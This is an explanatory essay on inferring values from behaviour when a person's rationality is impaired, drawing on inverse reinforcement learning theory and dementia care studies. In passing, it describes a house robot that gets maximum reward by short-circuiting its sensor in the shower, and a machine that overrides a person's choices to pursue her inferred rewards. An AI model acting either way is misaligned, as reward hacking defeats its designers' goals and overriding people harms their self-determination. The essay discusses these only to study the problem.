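# Learning human values when the observed person's rationality is changing or impaired

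## What an observer must assume to infer values from behaviour

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. Economists do this when they estimate how much drivers dislike a detour, engineers do it when they build machines that learn a task from human demonstrations, and carers do it when they decide what to offer a person who no longer speaks. All of them must assume something about how well the person's choices serve the person's values, because they cannot learn this from the behaviour alone. The assumption that people mostly pick what they like is usually close enough for a healthy adult making a familiar choice. It is much less safe when the person is still learning, or is tired, ill, injured or in cognitive decline, and many people in that position cannot speak up to correct a wrong guess.

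A small case from New Zealand shows the difficulty. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026) describe working with Dorothy, a 96-year-old care-home resident. In each session they laid six items on a table and asked her to choose one, then another from the rest, until the order of her choices gave a ranking. A drawing pad with pens came third, fourth or fifth. Dorothy and her carers had both said she liked drawing, but when the researchers came back for the next session, they found the pad and pens unused.

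Perhaps she likes drawing but needs help to begin. She may have been picking items to be polite, because she also kept offering the researchers tea and food. She asked "How much are you selling those for?", so she may have thought she was in a shop. Or she may have been picking at random. The researchers then changed their introduction to tell her that the items were already paid for and not for sale, and that she would offend nobody by disliking them. Over four sessions with the new wording, she picked the drawing pad only once, in last place.

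That result counts against random picking, since a random picker would not respond to a change of wording. The rest of her ranking also hardly moved, with a puzzle, colouring and Scrabble still on top. The result does not separate politeness from the mistaken belief about a sale, because the new wording addressed both. Her remarks about buying and selling fell from two a session to 0.3 while her polite remarks barely changed, which slightly favours the mistaken belief. However, this evidence comes from only one woman and a handful of sessions.

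### Reward function, policy and planner

Stating the problem mathematically requires three terms. A *reward function* assigns a number to how much a person values each outcome or action. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the person acts in each situation, and an observer can learn it by watching for long enough. The *planner* is whatever turns the person's reward function into a policy, including any skill, limits and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, meaning that planner p, applied to reward function R, yields policy π.

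An observer who knows a person's reward function and planner can predict their behaviour. If Dorothy values Scrabble above drawing, and her planner always takes the most valued item left on the table, she will pick Scrabble first. To infer her values, the observer starts from her policy, assumes a planner, and looks for a reward function that would have produced that policy.

The values an observer infers depend heavily on the planner it assumes. If Dorothy picks what she likes best, a middling rank for the drawing pad means she likes drawing moderately. If she picks to avoid hurting the feelings of whoever brought the items, the same rank gives almost no information about how much she likes drawing. If she reliably picked the option she liked least, the observer would have to reverse the ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann call the search for a matching planner and reward function "decomposing"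 the policy, and they proved that the policy alone never determines a unique pair.

### Two traditions with the same problem

In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 what objective a given controller could be optimising. Russell posed the question for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward from the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) presented the first algorithms for this. Two of them required the complete policy, and a third worked from a finite set of observed action sequences. All three assumed optimal behaviour. Even under that assumption, a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell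 called degeneracy. For example, a reward function that values everything equally makes every policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that favours the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

The method has since worked at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) highlights a model of route preferences that Google Maps engineers fitted to 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But ordinary route choice is close to the easiest case for the method, because travellers can see the outcome, get plenty of practice, and most of them want to reach their destination.

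In the 1980s behaviour analysts, psychologists who study how consequences shape what people do, were looking for ways to motivate people with profound disabilities who could not say what they liked. *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* (Guérin, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to Pace and colleagues, who in 1985 presented items one at a time and recorded which ones each person approached. This was an early *preference assessment*, a clinical procedure that offers items or activities and records what a person chooses, approaches or engages with. Pace and colleagues assumed that the items a person approached more often had more value as a *reinforcer*, meaning something the person will repeat an action to obtain. Clinicians can test that assumption by providing the item after a particular action and counting whether the person then does the action more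 often. Later versions offered two or more items at once, and behaviour analysts have since used the procedures in dementia care. The assumption that a person approaches what she values is a planner, meaning a model of how values lead to behaviour, although behaviour analysts do not usually write it down.

### Choice with mistakes: the Boltzmann model

If an observer assumes that a person always chooses optimally, a single mistake can lead the observer to infer the wrong values. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee nine times and coffee once, in identical circumstances. If he never errs, the only reward function that fits all ten choices values the two drinks equally, so the nine choices of tea are no evidence that he prefers it. An observer who wants to learn from imperfect people must allow for mistakes.

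The standard way of doing so is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value. For two options A and B, with values uA and uB, the formula is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(uA − uB))).

The number β, called the *rationality coefficient*, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person picks either option with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the better one (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). When choices have later consequences, each u stands for the long-run value of an option, including what it leads to.

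When two options differ in value by 1 and β = 2, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−2)), so the person picks the better option 88% of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure is 62%, not far above chance, but it rises to 82% if the value difference is 3. The model therefore assumes that people mostly confuse options of nearly equal value and seldom make large mistakes. This assumption can fail badly for someone who misunderstands what the options are.

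Rearranging the formula gives the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), as β(uA − uB). If a person chooses A 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2. From these same choices, an observer who assumes β = 2 infers a value difference of about 1, while one who assumes β = 0.5 infers a difference of about 4.

The randomness can also be explained in two ways. Rawat and Rust show that economists arrived at the same formula by supposing that people always choose what is best for them, but for reasons the observer only partly sees. If the hidden part of each option's value follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer, with β equal to one over the spread of the hidden part. Some work in inverse reinforcement learning instead treats the randomness as error. Both accounts give the same predictions, but the difference matters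 a good deal to a carer. When a woman who usually takes the newspaper leaves it one morning, the first account implies that she had a reason and the second that she made a mistake.

Researchers rarely measure β. Ghosal and colleagues note that much earlier work either fixed it by rule of thumb or left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods, which compute a probability for each candidate reward function, still require the designer to specify β. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, the standard approach also treats β as a fixed measure of overall noise, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). The paper argues that β should be lower wherever cognitive biases are likely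 to distort judgment. Holding β constant assumes that a person is equally reliable on all questions and at all times.

### What unlimited watching could determine

A quantity is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. More sessions will help a carer who has seen only three choices, but even a thousand sessions won't determine a quantity that is unidentifiable from that kind of data.

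Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 10 to the value of every item on Dorothy's table leaves every difference uA − uB unchanged, so the formula predicts the same choices. Doubling every value and halving β also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because the product β(uA − uB) stays the same. Observers therefore cannot recover the zero point or the unit of a reward function from such choices. For most purposes they need neither, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, shifting a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number preserves the order of preference. The missing unit matters when someone has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, or wants to know whether a preference is strong enough to justify some trouble or expense.

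When a person chooses between two items, the observer measures one number, how often she chooses A, but the model has three unknowns: uA, uB and β. The observer can identify only the product β(uA − uB). The sign of this product reveals which item she prefers, provided that β is positive. This condition assumes that she leans at least slightly towards what she values, and no number of choices between the two items can confirm it.

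### Four things an impairment may change

A person's values, beliefs, reliability in choosing, and ability to carry out or express a choice can each change without the others changing. Values belong to the reward function, and the other three belong to the planner. Changes in any of the four can look alike to an observer.

Dorothy may have stopped liking drawing. In that case her low ranking is accurate, the unused pad confirms it, and what she and her carers said about her tastes is out of date. Nothing would be wrong with her choosing, so an observer who is too quick to diagnose impairment would override what she wants now.

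A false belief can misdirect a person's choices without changing their values. Bigwood and colleagues report that participants in earlier dementia studies held back so as not to seem greedy, or thought they were helping with a taste test. Choices based on such beliefs may be sensible and consistent, so a high β does not protect an observer from inferring the wrong values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) replaces the true values in the formula with the person's current estimate of them, and assumes that this estimate approaches the truth over time. That assumption is reasonable for a healthy learner, but it may not hold for someone whose memory is failing.

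To recover beliefs from choices, the observer must also already know the person's values. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players. Economists could infer what servers believed about their chances because they could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. An observer can't assume a similarly clear goal for someone spending an afternoon in a care home.

A low β represents low reliability. The person's values and beliefs may be intact, but fatigue or lapses in attention lead them to answer the same question differently on different occasions. This pushes the frequencies of their choices towards chance, rather than steadily towards one wrong option. Dorothy's ranking was fairly stable, which is some evidence that low reliability was not her main problem.

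Some people know what they want but cannot communicate it or act on it. Nina, a 91-year-old in the same study, had trouble moving her head and could not look along a row of objects, so the researchers showed her one item at a time. If they had used a row, her choices might have reflected the items' positions rather than her preferences. To draw, a person has to remember that the pad is there, hold a pen and get started. Someone who fails at any of these can still enjoy drawing once somebody sits down with her.

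Odd behaviour need not mean that any of the four has changed. Anna, 96, spent less than 5% of her first sessions with the items on the table and talked to the researchers instead. When they talked with her for ten minutes beforehand and then told her they had paperwork to do, she spent on average 58% of the session with a book she had not touched before. She had wanted company more than a book, but the researchers had not included company in their list.

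Each change calls for a different response. If the person's values have changed, the observer should follow the new choices. If a belief is false, the observer should correct it and ask again. If the person cannot express a choice, the observer should find another way for them to communicate. Collecting more choices and averaging them corrects only for low reliability. Averaging polite or misunderstood choices makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on distinguishing an inability to optimise from a mistaken belief, even in healthy people.

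## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

Even an observer who watched a woman forever could not tell from her behaviour alone whether her values had changed or her way of acting on them had. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for an observer that knows her surroundings and her complete policy but not her planner, the process that turns her values into actions. Such an observer can already predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

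### What more watching can cure

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is that behaviour doesn't determine the zero point or unit of a reward function, which rarely matters. The other arises when the observer sees a person in too few environments. For example, a man who walks down a corridor to the garden every afternoon may like being in the garden, or he may like the walk. His carers can find out by giving him a room that opens onto the garden and seeing whether he still walks the corridor.

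Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. Attach any number h(s) to each situation s, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a with

r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

Here s′ is the situation that follows, E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the situations that might follow, and γ is the weight the person gives to the next moment relative to the present. In effect, the man gains h for each place he enters and loses it when he leaves, so the best course of action stays the same. That holds only while his actions lead where they used to. Once his room opens onto the garden, the old and new reward functions can predict different behaviour, so the move gives his carers new information. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

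The proof assumes that the person chooses rationally in both places. Without that assumption, new environments may not help. If the man stops going out after his move, one carer may conclude that he only ever liked the walk, and another that he likes the garden but finds the new room confusing. Both can adjust their explanations to fit whatever he does next, because a planner may contain a different quirk for every environment.

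Even when an observer knows an agent's goal and the agent is perfectly rational, its past behaviour may not show what it will choose in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that choose optimally given their internal model of the world, with an observer who can measure what they are aiming for. In one example, a system chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows how well each works. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. From the system's past behaviour, the observer can work out only that, according to the system's model, one treatment might be better by up to 0.4 or the other by up to 0.8, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1, so the system could choose either.

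### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward function. A complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could not have produced that behaviour under any reward function.

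The proof can look like a trick, since nobody believes in a woman whose actions have no connection with her values. But it shows what the observer is missing. To work out how probable a policy is for someone with values R, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The last term is the probability the observer gives to each planner before seeing any behaviour. The observer needs it to calculate the sum but cannot derive it from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

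Suppose a woman in a care home faces three choices each day and always makes them the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* explanations, which fit any policy but give the observer no useful information. The last three columns show the rewards each explanation assigns to her options.

| Situation | Her choice | Indifferent planner | Greedy planner | Anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
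| Breakfast | tea, not coffee | tea 0, coffee 0 | tea 1, coffee 0 | tea −1, coffee 0 |
| After lunch | garden, not lounge | garden 0, lounge 0 | garden 1, lounge 0 | garden −1, lounge 0 |
| Evening | radio, not television | radio 0, television 0 | radio 1, television 0 | radio −1, television 0 |

The indifferent planner from the proof makes her choose tea, the garden and the radio regardless of her values, so her rewards can all be zero. If her carers believed this, they would have no reason to offer her one thing rather than another.

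The greedy planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward, and the matching reward function gives 1 to each thing the person does and 0 to everything else. On this account she never makes a mistake, so if she knocks her tea over, she wanted to. Economists come close to this when they infer preferences directly from choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that as a fair approximation in many cases. They object only to concluding that someone who misses a goal must have wanted to miss it.

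The anti-greedy planner picks whatever has the lowest reward. If the sign of every reward is reversed, it also chooses tea, the garden and the radio, which would mean that she spends each day doing the things she likes least. A carer who believed this would bring her coffee and turn on the television.

Rawat and Rust describe a version of the greedy explanation for a person whose choices vary. It sets the reward of each action to the natural logarithm of the fraction of the time she takes it. If she takes tea 88% of the time and coffee the rest, tea gets −0.13 and coffee −2.12, and the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 then returns exactly 88% for tea. This method fits any behaviour perfectly. But under these rewards every situation has the same long-run value, so no place is worth travelling to. For the man in the corridor, this would mean that he values each step for its own sake and not as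 a way to reach the garden at the end.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Machine learning researchers usually get around results like Theorem 1 in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this would work here. They measured an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

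If a planner and reward function together fit the woman's policy, a program that outputs the pair needs only a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function in order to output the policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy also needs only a few more lines to output any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward function. For the greedy pair, one line defines the reward as 1 if the policy would take a given action and 0 otherwise, and another defines the planner, which picks the action with the largest reward.

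Suppose her policy takes 10,000 bits to write down and each of these conversions takes 50. Every explanation, including the true one, is then at least 9,950 bits long. The degenerate ones are at most 10,050 bits long, so they are at most 100 bits longer than the simplest possible explanation.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not remove the problem. The greedy pair runs slowly because it consults the policy once for every available action, so one might penalise running time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this penalty does not rule out the indifferent planner, and that it does not rule out the other two if the planner may read the program that computes the rewards. Penalising only complicated reward functions leaves the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, while penalising only complicated planners leaves the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the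 planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it should still admit mixtures, such as one that describes a woman as indifferent before noon and greedy afterwards.

Banning explanations that look like these would not solve the problem, because every sensible explanation has an equally detailed opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of each reward before planning, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the woman loves the garden, dislikes the lounge and sometimes loses track of time. The opposite explanation is that she hates the garden, likes the lounge, heads for what she hates and sometimes loses track of time. It fits every observation equally well. It is also barely longer, since it needs only two extra minus signs, and in most programming languages an instruction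 to take the smallest value is as short as one to take the largest.

### What is proved and what is argued

Theorem 1 holds without conditions, but the results about simplicity depend on the language the programs are written in. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long, and both results would then fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any explanation into a degenerate one, or into its opposite, adds at most c to its length. They prove that in such a language the degenerate explanations are at most c longer than the simplest one, and that an explanation and its opposite differ in length by at most c.

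Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify with a small c, since the conversions take only a few lines. But we judge this by inspecting the conversions, and how to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

The size of c also matters more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. A common version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so two explanations that differ by only 20 bits differ in probability by a factor of about a million. The razor would help if the true explanation were reliably a few bits shorter than its opposite, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

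Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, a reasonable explanation has to specify each bias in numerical detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle after hearing an argument. Third, nobody has found a simple method for extracting values from behaviour despite a very long search.

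The first of these arguments is the weakest. It shows that a reasonable explanation is complex, but a complete policy, covering everything a person would do in every situation, is enormously complex too. The shortest way to write that policy down might conceivably be to describe the person's actual wants and habits of thought. The argument from disagreement is stronger. If two people who know all of someone's behaviour still divide it differently into wants and mistakes, the division must contain information that the behaviour does not. This is not a proof, because one of the two may be wrong.

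If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favours the degenerate explanations over the reasonable one. Otherwise, the reasonable and degenerate explanations are all among the simplest candidates, and the observer still cannot choose between them.

### What a mistaken guess can cost

A helper has to act even when it doesn't know what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on the possible damage from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a study of agents that learn from a faulty reward signal. In one example, a house robot finds that it gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. *Regret* is how far an agent falls short of what it could have achieved had it known the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues proved that if every reward function and every kind of fault is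 possible, no strategy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible regret.

They proved it by pairing each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a carer chooses between radio and television for a resident on ten evenings. In one case radio is worth 1 and television 0, and in the mirror case the values are swapped. The evidence is the same in both, so the carer cannot adjust her choices to fit the case. If she plays the radio every evening, she loses nothing in the first case and 10 in the second. If she gives each five evenings, she loses 5 in both. Whatever she does, her losses across the two cases add up to 10, so she loses at least 5 in one of them.

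Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the behaviour that would serve her best. The bound covers the worst case, including reward functions that nobody would take seriously. A carer who is 99% sure that a resident leans towards what she likes can expect to lose very little by following the resident's choices. But the carer's confidence has to come from something other than those choices. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about the robot. If it avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for baking might be the faulty one. In their later results, they assume that only a limited number of situations can give false readings, and that the designers may have made some of them safe.

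The assumed planner also affects which actions count as helpful. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine that pursues a person's inferred rewards, and models her as choosing badly, can achieve more of those rewards by taking the choice away from her. If the model is wrong, the machine overrides someone who knew what she wanted. The formalism contains no notion of self-determination that would count against overriding her.

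### Where the missing assumptions come from

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, since the theorems apply to human observers too. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a person's values and what counts as an error. Courts and ethics committees make the same kind of assumptions when they decide which of a patient's wishes to follow.

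Such assumptions affect the conclusion even in simple cases. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay on inferring values from inconsistent people, includes an old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. He orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says that in that case he will have the blueberry. This looks irrational, because an option he doesn't want has changed his choice between the other two. But the same pattern appears when a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one, and when a large slice is added, she takes the medium. Most people would call Morgenbesser's choice a mistake and the guest's good manners. The essay proposes that something should count as a bias only if the person would agree that it is one. This gives the person some authority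 over the judgment, but it assumes that she can reflect on her choices and report the result, which many people with dementia cannot do.

Another way to get more information is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only four tens can beat, and Bob is betting as though he has them. She calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is sensible in both cases, given what she believes. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would still be assuming that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really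 represents that. If Alice is human, her friends could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but they would interpret this too using assumptions they already share.

### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

If behaviour cannot supply the planner, a modest set of assumptions might still be enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with twelve simulated people moving around small grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One simulated person was unbiased, while others had built-in biases, such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping into a penalty. The twelve also included versions that made random errors. A neural network had to learn how each of them planned and then infer the rewards. Shah and colleagues scored the network by the percentage of the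 maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is not enough by itself, because a person who always minimises the reversed rewards also plans consistently. So they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the network saw the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks and learned the planner from those. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal, so the network saw no rewards but started as an imitation of a perfect planner and then adjusted to the person's behaviour.

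Both versions beat a fixed planner, scoring about 90% and 86% on average. The same network scored 80% when trained to assume Boltzmann-rational choice and 67% when trained to assume perfect choice. However, the network only approximates planning, so the learned models scored about 87% for the unbiased simulated person, while an exact planning model scored 98%. Better networks could narrow that gap.

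When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal start, the network predicted behaviour better, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. For the unbiased person, it got 72% of moves right in new grids, compared with 64% with the near-optimal start. The inferred rewards scored only 2.6%, and this score was the same for all twelve simulated people, as one would expect if the rewards hardly depended on whom the network had watched. Ordinary training had produced something close to the indifferent planner of Theorem 1. An observer who judges a model of someone's values by how well it predicts her behaviour could therefore choose the worse model.

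Most of the people in these simulations were close to optimal, so the assumption of near-optimality that made the method work was true. It may be false for someone with a brain injury, and the way a person in decline plans may also change from month to month. It is easier to find some tasks with known rewards, since carers can be fairly sure about a few things, such as that a thirsty person wants a drink. Theorems on robustness address the separate question of how wrong an assumed planner can be before the inferred values become misleading.

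### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists get a unique answer from choices differently, by fixing some of the rewards in advance. Rawat and Rust explain why this works by counting unknowns. The woman in the care home has two options in each of three situations, so the observer has six rewards to find. Her choices give only three independent numbers, the probability of one option in each situation. If the observer fixes the reward of one option per situation, three unknowns remain and her choices determine them, provided the observer also knows how much weight she gives the future and what she expects each action to lead to. Economists call the fixed option a normalising or anchor action. In a study of people reading serial fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on the story to zero.

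This assumption is reasonable when the anchor has the assumed value. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed choices perfectly. Suppose an observer gives sitting still a reward of zero in every room, but the woman's chair in the lounge hurts her back. The observer may conclude that she goes to the garden because she likes it, and wrongly predict that she will keep going after somebody replaces the chair.

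Anchoring one option's value at zero does not rule out the possibility that the person chooses against her values. If coffee is fixed at zero and an observer who assumes she follows her values infers that tea is worth 2, an observer who assumes she chooses against them will infer from the same choices that tea is worth −2. The economists' method avoids this ambiguity by assuming from the start that people choose what is best for them.

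### When yes may mean no

A carer faces the same problem when a patient's behaviour fits both "she wants this and chooses well" and "she wants the opposite and chooses badly". Some patients do regularly give the opposite of the answer they mean. Mulroy, Core and colleagues (2023), in *Binary reversals*, studied 83 people with dementias that affect language or behaviour. They asked a carer or someone else close to each patient whether the patient confused pairs of opposites, most often "yes" and "no". All 21 patients with the non-fluent form of primary progressive aphasia, a dementia that begins with a breakdown of speech, had done so. So had 12 of the 27 with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which begins with changes in conduct. Some patients also nodded when they meant to shake their heads, or gave a thumbs up for a thumbs down, so switching to gestures does not reliably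 solve the problem.

Among patients with the behavioural variant, those who made reversals had worse language than those who did not, but similar behaviour and general thinking. Mulroy and colleagues take this as evidence that the fault lies in language. In the terms used here, the reward function may be intact while the planner reverses some of its answers.

Mulroy and colleagues recorded whether reversals happened but not how often, and a carer would need to know the rate. Suppose a woman says yes to tea on seven mornings out of ten. She may want tea every morning and give the wrong answer 30% of the time, or she may never want tea and give the wrong answer 70% of the time. Both explanations predict seven yeses in ten, so observing her for a thousand more mornings would not show which is right.

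A carer could ask a patient questions with known answers, such as whether her name is Margaret, and count the errors. This is like giving Shah and colleagues' network the true rewards for some tasks, and it relies on the same assumption of consistency, here that she reverses answers about tea as often as answers about her name. Marshall, Hardy and colleagues (2018), in *Primary progressive aphasia*, note that people who make these reversals often correct themselves unprompted. A carer who hears "yes, no, I mean no" takes the second answer as the true one. That is almost certainly right, but it rests on the normative assumption that a correction expresses what a person wants better than the words it replaces.

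## How a wrong rationality assumption distorts the inferred values

An observer who has settled on a planner will still get some of its details wrong. A carer may be right that a resident tends to choose what he likes, but misjudge how often he makes mistakes or how far ahead he thinks. This mismatch between the assumed planner and the real one is called *misspecification*, and it is unavoidable with people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) cites evidence that human behaviour differs detectably from behaviour simulated with the standard planners. Even for a person whose planner never changes, how much the mismatch distorts the inferred values depends on which detail is wrong.

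### Errors that do no harm

In Skalse and Abate's framework, a person with the true reward function R* acts through a planner g, so the observer sees the policy g(R*). The observer believes that the planner is f. Given unlimited data, it settles on a reward function R_H that satisfies

f(R_H) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if R_H is equivalent to R* for every R* the person might have. Skalse and Abate also require that f can produce the observed policy under some reward function, so that the observer never sees behaviour that its model rules out.

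Two reward functions can be equivalent by a weaker or a stricter standard. The weaker standard requires only that they make the same policies optimal. The stricter one also requires that they have the same *policy ordering*, the ranking of all possible ways of acting that a reward function implies. The weaker standard is enough for a helper who can always provide the best option, but a helper who sometimes has to offer the second best needs the stricter one.

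Their main tool is a lemma that an assumed model of behavior f is robust to the person's actual behavior g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R, where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. A wrong model is therefore harmless only if the person behaves just as the model predicts someone with equivalent values would.

The assumption of perfect choice fails this test for every possible error, under both standards. Even when the assumption is true, it cannot recover the policy ordering. For example, if a woman always takes tea, her choices don't show whether she would rather have juice or coffee when the tea runs out.

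The Boltzmann model does much better under the weaker standard. It recovers the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the person takes the action with the highest long-run value more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. The frequencies need not otherwise resemble the Boltzmann formula. So a patient who mixes up "yes" and "no" misleads the observer about what she wants only if she does so at least half the time.

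Under a wrong rationality assumption, inferring a person's full ranking of options is much harder than identifying her favourite. Suppose a woman likes tea best, then juice, then coffee, but the coffee is closest to her. She takes tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 10%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 infers that she values tea above coffee by ln(60/30) = 0.69, and coffee above juice by ln(30/10) = 1.10. The observer correctly identifies tea as her favourite but wrongly ranks coffee above juice, so when the tea runs out it will bring her coffee, the drink she likes least.

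Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model preserves the full policy ordering only if the sole error is in the value of β. This follows from the lemma, because only three changes to a reward function, alone or in combination, leave the policy ordering intact. These are multiplying every reward by the same positive number, applying the shift by h(s) described earlier for the man in the corridor, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. The last two do not affect how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves, and the first has the same effect as changing β, so an error in β alters the size of the inferred differences but not the ranking.

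The Boltzmann model preserves the ordering only if the sole error is in one overall β. The ordering can change if β varies with the time of day or the kind of question, or if the person's choices also reflect politeness or a habit of taking the nearest item. A rival model, *maximum causal entropy*, describes a person who trades off reward against variety in her actions. It is just as strict, since it preserves the ordering only if the sole error is in the weight she puts on variety.

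### Errors about time and consequences

These guarantees hold only if the observer also knows the person's discount rate γ, which is the weight they put on the future, and what they expect each action to lead to. An error in either can change which policies look optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small error is not guaranteed to leave the inferred ordering similar to the true one. In 2023 they had presumed that it would.

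The distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in exactly the reverse order. Almost all pairs lie near 0.5, so two reward functions at that distance are roughly unrelated. If the assumed discount factor γ differs at all from the real one, the observer cannot be sure of inferring a reward function closer than 0.5 to the true one. This holds for the perfect-choice, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

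A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose a man can go straight to lunch, which is worth 0, or go to an exercise class first. The class is worth *a* during the session and *b* afterwards, for a total of *a* + γ*b*. The true value of *a* is −8, because the exercises hurt, and the true value of *b* is 10, because he feels better all afternoon. With γ = 0.9, the total is −8 + 9 = 1, so he usually goes.

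An observer who knows that γ is 0.9 infers from his attendance that a + 0.9b = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, but all of them make the class worth 1, so the ambiguity does no harm. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.89 infers that a + 0.89b = 1. One solution is a = 179 and b = −200. At his real γ, those values make the class worth 179 − 180 = −1, and a helper who acted on them would keep him from attending.

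No carer would believe in a reward of 179 followed by a penalty of 200, and an observer who favours modest values would avoid that solution. The closer the assumed γ is to the real one, the more extreme the rewards must be before the conclusion flips. Larger errors are more worrying because ordinary values can flip it. If the observer assumes that γ is 0.5, the values a = 4 and b = −6 fit his attendance perfectly, but at his real γ they make the class worth −1.4.

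Errors of that size are plausible, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. The assumed form of discounting may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply over the near future and more gently after that. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant rate instead.

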